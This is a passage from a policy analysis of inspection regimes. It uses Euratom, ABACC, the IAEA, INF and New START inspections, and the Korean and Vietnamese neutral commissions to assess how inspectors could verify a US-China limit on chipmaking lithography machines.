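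The Commission went beyond a warning in only one of the eight sanction cases since 1990 that Mildenstein lists for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

| Year | Operator | Country | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Advanced Nuclear Fuels, Lingen | Germany | Administration for four months |
| 1992 | UKAEA, Dounreay | United Kingdom | Warning |
| 1994 | Escuela Tecnica Superior | Spain | Warning |
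| 1994 | ATUE, Cadarache | France | Warning, unpublished |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | United Kingdom | Warning |
| 1997 | Enusa, Juzbado | Spain | Warning |
| 2005 | UKAEA, Harwell | United Kingdom | Warning, unpublished |
| 2006 | British Nuclear Group, Sellafield | United Kingdom | Warning, withdrawn in 2009 |

The Lingen case began on 8 May 1990, when workers at the fuel plant left a pallet with two containers outside, next to the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. The two containers still held three boxes with about 147 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. Three days later another employee loaded them onto a lorry with 72 empty containers. He saw the radiation labels, assumed they were out of date, and replaced them with labels marked "empty".

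The lorry took the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle. The company's American parent, in Richland, Washington, found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check. Advanced Nuclear Fuels told the Commission the next day.

The European Commission accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything, but in its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) it judged the negligence too serious for a warning and placed the company under administration for four months. The administrators could see every document and give any instruction to managers or staff, though only on safeguards matters.

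Article 83 requires the Commission and the state to choose the administrators together. The Commission gave Germany until 15 August to agree. The German government's letter of agreement bears that date, according to the European Commission (1990) decision that appointed the board. The treaty doesn't say what happens if the state refuses. Germany agreed in 1990, but China could use this gap to block any administrator for SMIC, and the United States could do the same for Intel.

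The company appealed to the Court of Justice in October, which automatically suspended the sanction under Article 83. The Commission asked the Court to enforce it anyway. The Court agreed on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end, noting that the company did not object to the administration running for the full four months (the Court's *Order of the Court* (1990) gives the timetable). In its final judgment in January 1993, the Court held that an accidental breach is still a breach, that the Commission may punish a breach that has already ended, and that the company's cooperation did not make the penalty excessive.

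The sanction came quickly, less than three months after the lorry left. The detection was less impressive, because the inspectors learned of the missing uranium from the company, which had learned of it from its American parent company. Punishing a company that reports its own mistake within a day might also make other companies slower to report theirs. That risk would be greater between rival states, because a government could tell its companies to stay quiet.

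### A pond nobody could see into

Under Article 82, the Commission can order a member state's government to end a breach by a deadline. If the government misses it, the Commission or another member state can take the case to the Court without the preliminary exchanges that EU law normally requires.

The Commission used this power against Britain over B30, a group of old storage ponds for used fuel at Sellafield. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the ponds held an estimated 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, about 400 kilograms of it in sludge on the floor. The water was too murky and the radiation too high for inspectors to check the contents properly. They had complained about the accounting for a decade.

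On 30 March 2004 the Commission ordered Britain to produce an action plan for Sellafield by 1 June. The energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said the problem "calls into question the credibility of our safeguards", according to The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines*. A British government spokesman was surprised that the Commission had used Article 82.

Britain replied by the deadline, but de Palacio dismissed the reply as a draft with "no clear timetable", according to The Irish Times' *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield*. On 3 September the Commission decided to refer the matter to the Court. Two weeks later a British minister said the government was still waiting for the formal grounds and wanted a cooperative dialogue (Hansard, 2004). In October 2005 an Irish minister told the Irish parliament that the dispute was still going on (Oireachtas,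 2005).

Cloudy pond water kept inspectors from measuring the plutonium. British officials had not refused them access, so an access order under Article 81 would have achieved little. The remedy was years of expensive engineering. Although the Commission had the strongest legal powers of any nuclear inspectorate, the plutonium went unmeasured during the ten years of complaints. Inspectors at a chip plant would face a milder form of the same problem, because they would have to stop production to look inside a working scanner.

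The Commission did somewhat better with a separate complaint about Sellafield's bookkeeping. It issued a warning in February 2006, though the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* (2006) states that the Commission had not found any material lost or diverted. The company appealed in April, which suspended the warning after about ten weeks. The two sides then paused the case and negotiated a programme of improvements. The Commission withdrew the warning in August 2009, after its staff had checked the results on site, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the Polish edition of its summary.

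So the formal sanction was hardly ever in force, but the bookkeeping improved. The threat of a judgment seems to have helped mainly because both sides believed the Court would make the final decision.

### How much the clean record proves

Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, wrote that nobody had detected a major case of diversion since the treaty took effect in 1958. Kilb, who worked for Euratom, credited the Commission's powers to inspect, take states to court and punish companies.

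These powers may well have helped, but the members also had little reason to cheat. Britain and France could make nuclear weapons openly, because the treaty let them set material aside for defence. Most of the others were American allies under American protection. Their companies traded with each other, and their governments had many other interests at stake in the same Court and union. An inspectorate with weaker powers would also have had a good record in those conditions.

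The Commission's inspectors mainly compare declarations with what is at declared sites. Mildenstein notes that Euratom does not routinely use methods such as environmental sampling to search for undeclared activities, so inspectors might not have found a secret workshop. A lithography inspectorate that worked the same way would miss any machines that Chinese companies had built for themselves and not declared.

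The Commission also concludes more each year than its measurements show. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission (DG TREN) activities carried out during 2006* (2007) reports that the Commission was satisfied that nobody had diverted nuclear material from its declared use, in the same year that it issued the warning over Sellafield's accounts. Among allies, such a conclusion can rest partly on trust that the British were untidy rather than dishonest. An American inspector who found the same gap in SMIC's records, or a Chinese inspector who found one in Intel's, could not rely on such trust.

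## How independent are the inspectors, and who checks their work?

Without mutual trust, the United States and China would both want to know whom the inspectors really answered to. An inspector's own government may press for a particular finding. The two governments may quietly agree to overlook a breach. Inspectors may also grow too friendly with the company whose plant they visit, which is usually called capture.

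Pressure from inspectors' own governments is the bigger danger in cross-inspection. ABACC's inspectors return to jobs in their own country's nuclear sector after each mission. Euratom's inspectors make their careers at the European Commission, where national governments have little influence over them. Euratom is more exposed to this pressure when its inspectors work in their home countries, because their own governments have the most to gain from a lenient report there.

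Collusion is also easier under the ABACC model than in Euratom. The two governments control both the list of inspectors and the governing Commission, so if both wanted to ignore a breach, nobody inside the agency could do much about it. In Euratom, far more governments would have to keep the breach secret. A supranational inspectorate for the United States and China alone would lack that protection because only two governments would belong to it and fund it. They could agree to cut its budget or appoint a timid director.

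Capture is more likely in a permanent inspectorate that returns to the same sites, as Euratom's did at Sellafield. ABACC's changing teams from across the border are less at risk, but they belong to the industry they inspect. In the 1990s, enrichment experts from Argentina and Brazil met about every six months to discuss and criticise how ABACC inspected enrichment plants. Their advice was probably useful, but it gave the industry's specialists a say in how ABACC checked their own plants. A chip inspectorate would need similar advice, though an American engineer is unlikely to be lenient with SMIC in the hope of a job there.

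### Would a rival's inspectors look harder?

Cross-inspection gives inspectors a reason besides pay to be thorough. Marzo said that Argentine and Brazilian inspectors were proud to represent their countries and felt a heavy responsibility, because a nuclear weapon in the neighboring country would be very bad for them. Likewise, an American inspector who overlooked undeclared scanners in Shanghai, or a Chinese inspector who did so in Arizona, would feel they had failed their own country.

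A rival's inspectors may have a reason to overstate violations. If Washington wanted a way out of the agreement, its inspectors could present a missing maintenance log at SMIC as evidence of a secret production line. Beijing could do the same with a gap in Intel's records. Each government would know this and discount the other side's inspection reports, including the accurate ones. A government about to sign a trade deal may instead prefer its inspectors to find nothing.

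A dispute over Iran shows why a third party has to weigh the evidence one rival presents against another. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, complained at the UN General Assembly that the IAEA had not acted on documents about Iran's nuclear plans. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, replied that it did not take any information at face value, according to Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal. The documents may have been sound, but Israel had an obvious interest in what the IAEA concluded from them. If Israel and Iran had only inspected each other, there would have been no third party to examine the claim.

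ABACC pairs Argentine and Brazilian officers, so officers from both countries consider an Argentine inspector's suspicion about a Brazilian plant. This reduces the risk of overstatement. In a US-China agency, the paired officers might just have the same dispute at the agency's office instead of at the plant.

### Pay, oaths and instructions from home

When an audience member asked Marzo whether the two governments tried to steer ABACC's conclusions, he replied, "I never feel any pressure on my activities", and added that he thought the Argentines would say the same. This is weak evidence, because an ABACC officer could hardly say otherwise in public. His explanation is more useful, because he said both governments wanted to show the world that ABACC was a serious organisation, and interference would have undermined that. The United States and China would have less reason to avoid interfering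 if they mainly wanted to convince each other.

Marzo said ABACC's officers earned about twice the average for similar positions in Argentina and Brazil, partly to make them independent. The Brazilian officers paid no tax in Brazil. The visiting inspectors received a generous daily allowance, but their governments still paid their salaries. The pay arrangements therefore did more to protect the independence of the officers who planned and evaluated inspections than that of the inspectors who visited the plants.

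A supranational body tries to make its staff independent of their home governments. European Commission officials normally hold permanent posts after probation, so they don't depend on their governments to keep their jobs. The EU pays them from its own budget and taxes their salaries itself. Its staff rules forbid them to seek or take instructions from any government. The IAEA's statute has a similar ban, and its member states promise not to try to influence the staff. International officials usually agree to follow such rules in an oath or a signed declaration.

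These protections work well for a German official in Luxembourg, who has little to fear from displeasing the German government. Americans and Chinese in a joint inspectorate would have families, property and future careers in one of the two rival countries. Few would stay for life in any case, because lithography changes so fast that the inspectorate would keep needing engineers fresh from industry.

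Both governments have also reached into international organisations before. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans who worked at the United Nations or applied to work there. In 2018 China detained Meng Hongwei, the Chinese president of the police organisation Interpol, during a trip home, and Interpol soon received his resignation. A Chinese court later convicted him of bribery. (Meng was a serving Chinese vice-minister as well, so he never had the independence that a career inspector should have.)

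Nationals of the two countries could probably count machines honestly, but they are much less likely to feel free to sign a finding against their own government. A supranational inspectorate could avoid this conflict by sending Americans only to China and Chinese inspectors only to the United States, but it would then have the same problems as cross-inspection.

### Did Euratom inspect itself?

To outsiders, Euratom looked like a group of friendly countries inspecting themselves. In 1958 Sterling Cole, the American who first headed the IAEA, fought to stop the United States from accepting Euratom's inspections in place of the IAEA's. He warned that other regions would demand the same privilege, giving a hypothetical "Latinatom" as an example. He failed because the Eisenhower administration was eager to support European integration.

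The Soviet Union raised the matter again during talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards. In April 1967, *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* (Hughes, 1967) informed the State Department of the continuing Soviet objections. Moscow insisted that the article on safeguards mention only the IAEA, while West Germany and other Euratom members resisted IAEA inspections in Western Europe.

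A declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State (2018) describes how the two superpowers overcame this. The chief American negotiator, William Foster, pointed out that Euratom legally owned all the civilian fissile material in its member countries. Four Euratom sites were closed even to officials of their host countries unless Euratom agreed. Foster argued that if Moscow wanted the IAEA to cover these sites, the IAEA would need an agreement with Euratom.

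On 1 September 1967 the Soviet ambassador, Roshchin, offered wording that let countries make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Foster took this to mean the IAEA would verify Euratom's system, not replace it. Some allies were less happy. Italy complained that the draft did not treat Euratom and the IAEA as equals, and feared that IAEA safeguards would apply automatically if the two had not reached an agreement within two years.

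Two hostile powers had thus settled an argument about one side's inspectors by adding a verifier to which both belonged. The arrangement took almost another decade to put into practice. According to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark*, Euratom, seven of its member states and the IAEA signed their agreement in April 1973, and it took effect on 21 February 1977.

The *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* requires the IAEA to check Euratom's findings with "independent measurements and observations" (Centre for International Law, 1973). Euratom may object to a particular IAEA inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated objections would impede inspections, the IAEA's Board of Governors takes up the matter. A Western European government could use this rule to avoid a Soviet inspector, but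 it would have to answer to the Board if it kept rejecting everyone.

The agreement also protects commercial secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and Euratom can require it to study especially sensitive design documents on Euratom's premises. Chipmakers would want at least this much protection for their circuit patterns.

### One job, one person

Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA had to make its own measurements but also avoid "unnecessary duplication" of Euratom's work. For years its inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors or worked alongside them, which was very inefficient. In *Safeguards in the European Union*, Thorstensen and Chitumbo counted more than 300 samples that the IAEA took in the Euratom countries in 1990. They assumed Euratom had taken at least as many, although about half the total would have been enough. The two organisations were also developing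 separate video surveillance systems.

A joint review in 1991 found that the IAEA was putting far more effort into these countries than elsewhere and wasting its resources, according to *How Euratom evaluates five years new partnership approach IAEA*. On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, and the European energy commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, signed the New Partnership Approach. Blix told the IAEA's board that an equal partnership was acceptable but handing the IAEA's tasks to Euratom was not. The IAEA still had to see everything it needed and draw its own conclusions.

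The main working rule was "one job, one person": one inspector would now do each task that two had done, with quality checks that let both organisations rely on the result. A single inspector from either organisation could make the quarterly visits to an ordinary power reactor. Euratom's staff could install and remove the sealed surveillance units, which carried devices to show where they had been. Officials from both organisations then reviewed the results together in Luxembourg.

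Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, reported that the agency's inspection effort had fallen sharply by the mid-1990s. The figures below are IAEA inspector-days per year. Mixed-oxide fuel contains plutonium, so it needs closer watching than ordinary uranium fuel.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Another mixed-oxide fuel plant | 410 | 290 |
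| A uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All sites under the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The partnership was not the only cause of the fall in days of work, since two large plants had shut down and the plant in the first row was not fully operating. The IAEA has reported a smaller fall of nearly 25 percent, but in the number of its inspections rather than in days of work.

The savings made the IAEA more dependent on the inspectors it was supposed to check. At a reactor where a Euratom inspector worked alone, the IAEA's independence depended on seals, surveillance equipment and the joint reviews. This is reasonable for countries that nobody expects to cheat. Södersten concludes that the IAEA won its early power struggle with Euratom, and doubts that these countries need two layers of inspection. Between the United States and China, a second check would be worth a good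 deal of duplicated work, at least in the first years.

### Six inspectors in a small laboratory

Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement in December 1991, five months after the treaty that created ABACC. The two countries accepted an outside check much sooner after creating their agency than Euratom's members had.

The protocol, printed in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), lists the principles that guide the IAEA and ABACC. Each must reach independent conclusions, but they must coordinate as far as possible and, in particular, avoid needlessly duplicating ABACC's safeguards. The principles also include joint work where feasible and the protection of technological secrets.

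Under the protocol, ABACC sends the IAEA changes in the nuclear inventory every month, along with its reports on all inspections under the agreement. When both need samples, they take them together from the same randomly selected items. This helps guard against an inspector or laboratory that overstates its findings, because the IAEA's sample from the same item should give a similar result. The IAEA must also take ABACC's inspections into account when it decides how often and how intensively to inspect. If the two disagree over this, a liaison committee can discuss the problem and propose solutions, but it can't impose one.

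Marzo said that staying independent conflicted with avoiding duplication, and that this was "always very difficult" in daily work. Five or six inspectors from the IAEA and ABACC sometimes crowded into a very small laboratory that held only a few kilograms of material, perhaps natural uranium. Each agency put its own seal on the same container. IAEA inspectors wanted to be independent, so they brought their own analysers from Vienna to identify nuclear material by its radiation, but they borrowed ABACC's when one broke.

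In February 1995 ABACC drafted guidelines for sharing electronic seals that both it and the IAEA could read, and the two agencies were still negotiating them when Marzo spoke. He compared the guidelines to water with sugar because they required so little. He blamed the IAEA's reluctance on 25 years of difficult dealings with Euratom.

The IAEA reasonably worried that a borrowed analyser might give whatever reading its owner had arranged. Marzo suggested that the IAEA use ABACC's analyser but calibrate it with the IAEA's own standard, a reference sample whose contents the IAEA already knew, so that it could trust the readings.

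### What could take the IAEA's place?

Euratom and ABACC both now have an outside check on their findings, but each once worked without one. Euratom did so for almost twenty years. ABACC carried out inspections for about two years before the Quadripartite Agreement took effect, and Marzo thought the delay had given it useful time to prepare. A US-China agency could also start without an outside check, but no international body could step in later to provide one. The IAEA has neither the mandate nor the engineers to inspect lithography machines.

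An outside verifier reassures other countries that two countries that inspect each other are not covering for each other, and it provides another set of measurements when the two disagree. Argentina and Brazil were already cooperating, so they mainly needed to reassure others. The United States and China would need the extra measurements more, since few people would suspect them of covering for each other. Countries such as Japan and the Netherlands would still worry about collusion if they limited their own sales or production in return.

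A neutral technical secretariat would be the closest substitute. Both countries would send it their declarations and inspection reports, which its staff would compare with each other and with any sales records from ASML. It would need only a small staff and could leave the most sensitive documents at the plants. But if it only read reports, it could find contradictions without knowing which side was wrong. This is why the IAEA checks Euratom with its own measurements. The secretariat would also need secure funding, because otherwise either government could cripple it by not paying.

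Third-country inspectors could go into the plants and look for themselves. They would have less reason than Americans or Chinese to exaggerate or to protect either side, but finding suitable people would be hard. Much of the world's expertise is in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Beijing would see most of these inspectors as friends of Washington, and both SMIC and Intel would see some of them as competitors. Engineers from countries without an advanced chip industry would be more acceptable but would need long training. The agreement would also have to let each government reject individual inspectors, with a limit on repeated refusals like the one in the IAEA's agreements. (Giving neutral officials a vote to break ties is a separate matter, because an inspector can report facts without deciding what happens next.)

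Shared instruments would reduce the need for neutral inspectors. An exposure counter, power meter or camera on each declared machine could send the same data to both governments at the same time, so neither side's inspectors could exaggerate or omit a reading. Euratom and IAEA officials set a modest precedent when they reviewed surveillance results together in Luxembourg, though they had far less reason to suspect each other.

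The United States and China would find it hard to agree on who should build the exposure counters. An American counter in a Shanghai plant might transmit more than it should, and a Chinese one might be designed to miss some exposures. The two countries could build the counters together, and the host could pick some at random to take apart before installation. As Marzo suggests, each side could also test the installed counters with its own reference equipment. Even counters that worked as agreed would reveal how busy a plant was, which chipmakers would rather keep secret.

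Shared instruments seem the best place to start, because neither country would have to trust the other's inspectors or find many neutral experts. A few third-country inspectors could then deal with broken seals and disputed readings. People would still have to search for undeclared machines, since a counter records only the machine it is attached to.

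## What happened when hostile powers inspected each other or shared one inspection body?

The Cold War and its aftermath offer better evidence than ABACC or Euratom of how inspectors would fare between governments that deeply distrust each other. Argentina and Brazil were ending an old rivalry when they created ABACC, and Euratom's founders were military allies, so neither body's record can show this. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, sent their own officers to inspect each other's missile sites without setting up a joint agency. In Korea and Vietnam, the hostile sides instead relied on a commission of third countries. The Korean case is especially relevant because American and Chinese forces were on opposite sides of the agreement the inspectors monitored.

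### American and Soviet officers at missile bases

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 they had destroyed 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

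Every inspector worked for one of the two governments. The Americans came from the On-Site Inspection Agency, then a new part of the Defense Department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*. The treaty's inspection protocol, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them. Each government proposed lists of up to 200 names, and the other could reject anyone on them. Accepted inspectors received visas valid for at least two years. The United States and China could copy this rule to keep surprise visits secret.

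Before a surprise inspection, the Americans gave Moscow at least 16 hours' notice that a team of up to ten was coming, but did not say where it would go. The team named the base between four and 24 hours after landing. The Soviets then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the base, and nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors had 24 hours to inspect the base, accompanied by escorts. Soviet teams had the same rights in the United States.

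Neither government had to give a reason for such a visit or ask permission, but each had a quota. The treaty, in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, allowed each side 20 visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in total. Inspectors also checked the opening inventories and watched the missiles being destroyed, which brought the totals to 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successor states. The Americans had more sites to inspect, with 133 declared on the Soviet side and 31 on their own.

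Several of the rules protected secrets and would suit a chip plant. Inspectors could search only rooms, vehicles and containers big enough to hold a banned item. Only the escorts could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, which made two prints, one for each government. Because a scanner is large, a similar size rule would keep inspectors out of the filing cabinets, but not out of the production hall.

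The treaty also counted the longest stage of a dismantled missile as a whole missile. An agreement on lithography machines could likewise count one essential part, such as the projection optics, as a whole machine, so that a plant could not shorten its list by taking machines apart.

The nine-hour journey would be a bigger problem for lithography than it was for missiles. Both countries had promised not to hide missiles from the other's satellites, so a convoy that left a base before the inspectors arrived might be photographed. Satellites cannot photograph the inside of a chip plant, so the plant would need seals or cameras already in place to show that nobody had touched the machines while the inspectors were traveling.

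### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The treaty also let each country post up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one factory in the other country, day and night, for 13 years. The Soviets watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that used to make rocket motors for American Pershing missiles. The Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty permitted.

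The Americans at Votkinsk always worked in pairs, patrolling a 4.7-kilometre perimeter and checking every vehicle that left, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who lived there from 1991, wrote that 30 people shared about two and a half acres. They had to ask permission a day ahead to go out, and the Russians often refused. The Soviet inspectors in Utah had more comfortable quarters, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, according to an official American history republished by the Federation of American Scientists.

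The worst dispute was about CargoScan, an X-ray machine. The banned and permitted missiles looked alike from outside, so the Americans wanted to X-ray each railcar and measure the missile's second stage. In February 1990 Soviet officials objected to the safety rules, the storage of the tapes and the joint operating procedures. The American commander answered each objection by citing the treaty and an agreement the two sides had signed two months earlier.

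On 1 March a railcar came out carrying a missile. The Soviets would not let the Americans scan it, and both sides agreed to leave it in a building at the gate, under American watch, while their governments talked. On the evening of 9 March the Soviets moved it out. The American commander declared that they had denied his government its treaty rights. He had the missile's canister opened for a visual check, which the treaty allowed eight times a year. Two more railcars left unscanned the same day, according to the history on the Federation of American Scientists site.

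Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on some technical changes. By the end of March the scanner was working.

The inspectors could not stop the railcars, but they saw them leave, and the US government knew at once. The two foreign ministers had good reason to settle the matter quickly because they were also negotiating a larger treaty on long-range missiles. At a chip plant, inspectors stationed permanently at the loading dock could count scanner-sized crates going in and out without entering the clean room.

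Under the INF Treaty, inspectors wrote a factual report, the host could add comments, and both sides signed it. Only the governments could judge whether a country had broken the treaty, as Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Either government could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission in Geneva to discuss problems. The commission met 26 times in 13 years and made 16 amendments to the inspection procedures, but the treaty gave it no way to settle a disagreement between the two governments.

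The United States later accused Russia of having a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. Russia denied it, and years of meetings made little progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). The United States called the treaty's commission together in October 2016, but the commission had no inspectors to send. The right to inspect had expired in May 2001, and even before then, surprise visits had covered only listed sites. Both countries suspended the treaty in February 2019, and it lapsed that August, according to a later edition of the report.

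The missile ban had no end date, but its inspections lasted only 13 years. A permanent ceiling on lithography machines would need permanent inspections.

### New START and the pause that never ended

The United States and Russia again used national inspectors under New START, a treaty they signed in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. An earlier treaty, START I, had allowed 28, but each New START inspection covered more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet at least twice a year to deal with problems.

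The two countries carried out 328 inspections between the treaty's start in February 2011 and the last inspections in March 2020. At the maximum of 36 a year between them, that many would take just over nine years, almost exactly the length of that period. So they seem to have used their full quotas every year, even after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions.

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. From mid-2021 they discussed how to resume. In August 2022, about six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States gave notice of an inspection, and Russia closed its sites to inspectors. Russia cited a provision in the treaty's protocol and complained that its inspectors had trouble reaching American sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia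 Suspends New START*. American officials replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from carrying out inspections in the United States.

The consultative commission could have taken up the complaint, but it had last met in October 2021, according to PBS's *U.S. accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms treaty by denying inspections*. It was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting a day before. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, gave technical reasons and political ones, including the war in Ukraine. He called it "not a cancellation, but a postponement", the Arms Control Association reported. Russia later refused to set a new date.

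President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and wanted France and Britain to join the arms control talks. Neither demand concerned inspections. Russia also stopped exchanging data but promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid, but this had no practical effect. American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during 2024. Inspectors used to check the number of warheads on individual missiles, and without them the United States could only estimate it.

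New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, according to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a Russian state media report. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

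By the end of those six months, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Inspections have not resumed.

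The American inspectors had already gone home, so Russia could refuse inspections without expelling anyone, which made refusing easier. A US-China agreement could make a similar refusal more conspicuous by giving every pause a fixed end date. But even a better clause would probably not have got American officers onto Russian missile bases in 2022, when American weapons were killing Russian soldiers. Inspections of chip plants might survive sanctions and tariff disputes, as New START inspections survived Russia's annexation of Crimea, but they probably wouldn't survive a war over Taiwan.

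### Apples and scrap metal in North Korea

The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting in Korea and barred both sides from increasing their forces there. Each side could relieve soldiers one for one. It could also replace worn-out weapons piece for piece, but only through ten named ports, airfields and railway towns, five in the North and five in the South. A limit on lithography machines would need a similar replacement rule, since they wear out too.

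The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission had to check all this. The American-led United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Koreans and Chinese chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's troops had not fought in Korea. Each member supplied and employed its own officers, who worked in 20 teams with equal numbers from the two camps. Ten teams stayed at the ports of entry, and ten waited at Panmunjom, on the ceasefire line, to investigate complaints. These details are from Jonsson (2006), *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*.

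The teams in the North had very little to inspect. They had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. At Manpo they checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched what the North Koreans had declared. In November 1953, Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, visited the railway stations at Sinuiju, on the Chinese border, with a party of about 30. They found boxes of apples at one station and scrap metal at the other. Grafström thought real control would take about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

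James Lee, a former adviser to the United Nations Command, wrote that there was strong evidence that North Korea had brought in military aircraft by other routes. If so, the perfect match between declarations and cargoes at Manpo did not show that it had declared all the military equipment it brought in.

Either side could ask for a special investigation, but the commission had to agree to send a team. In October 1953 the United Nations Command asked for one at Uiju airfield, where it believed the North had smuggled in crated jet fighters. The Polish and Czechoslovak members asked how anyone could have done that and refused to send a team. After several meetings and a dispute over the wording of the request, a team went and found no crates. The Swiss member then asked for the flight log, to see whether the fighters at the base had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander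 refused to show it.

Back at Panmunjom, the Czechoslovaks proposed a joint report stating that the aircraft had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign it, so the commission reported nothing. It had failed in the same way in August, when the North Koreans and Chinese asked it to investigate prison camps in the South. With two votes on each side, it could not produce even a short factual report like those American and Soviet officers later signed together at missile bases.

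The South was more open at first, although Grafström found the United Nations Command careless with its paperwork. From April 1954 the South imposed much the same restrictions as the North. South Korea's government had never regarded the commission as neutral, and around the New Year of 1955 its chief of police advised the Poles and Czechoslovaks to leave "peacefully", since he could not guarantee their safety. American officials believed the Poles and Czechoslovaks were spying.

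The Swedes and Swiss had also lost patience by then and wanted to shrink or close the commission. But they refused to withdraw under American pressure because that would have damaged their relations with China and the Soviet Union. The North Koreans and Chinese wanted the commission to stay.

On 31 May 1956 the United Nations Command's representative, General Robert Gard, announced that the inspection rules no longer applied in the South and gave the teams there ten days to leave. He blamed the North and the Polish and Czechoslovak members. The North had filed 162 reports on incoming weapons and mentioned no aircraft, while his own side had filed 1,969 reports. He did not mention the restrictions in the South. The armistice allowed changes only by mutual agreement, so this withdrawal broke its terms. By 12 June all the inspection teams were back at Panmunjom.

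The Americans had another motive, which was to modernise their forces in Korea. In January 1955 their commander there had proposed scrapping both the commission and the limits on weapons. In June 1957 the United Nations Command suspended the ban on new weapons as well, five weeks after Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had announced that atomic warheads would go to South Korea. The failed inspections gave Washington a good argument for what it already wanted to do. A government tired of a limit on chipmaking could likewise cite a deadlocked inspectorate as a reason to drop the limit.

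The commission still exists but no longer carries out inspections. Sweden and Switzerland remain at Panmunjom, but Czechoslovakia left in 1993 and Poland in 1995, according to Dodis, the Swiss diplomatic documents project.

### An Indian chair in Vietnam

A fifth member would have prevented the tied votes in Korea. The commission that dealt with prisoners of war after the armistice had the same four members plus India, which chaired it, according to Charles University's *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*. It operated for only six months, so it provides little evidence about long-term inspections.

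The Geneva agreements of 1954, which ended France's war in Indochina and divided Vietnam, provide a longer test. India chaired the supervisory commission for Vietnam, and the other members were Canada and Poland. According to Legion Magazine, the organisers first asked Belgium to take the Western seat, but the Chinese and Vietnamese objected to a former colonial power.

The three governments sent their own soldiers and civilians to serve on inspection teams of three or six people, with equal numbers from each country and an Indian in charge. Teams tried to report unanimously, but a member who disagreed could submit a minority report, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*.

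The inspection teams stationed at fixed points had to agree unanimously before acting, and by the time they agreed, any activity that might have embarrassed the host had usually ended. The Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control* states that the teams never found anything, because North and South Vietnam both made sure of it while they imported weapons. The Indian chairmen could not prevent these delays, since a single Polish or Canadian officer could hold up a visit.

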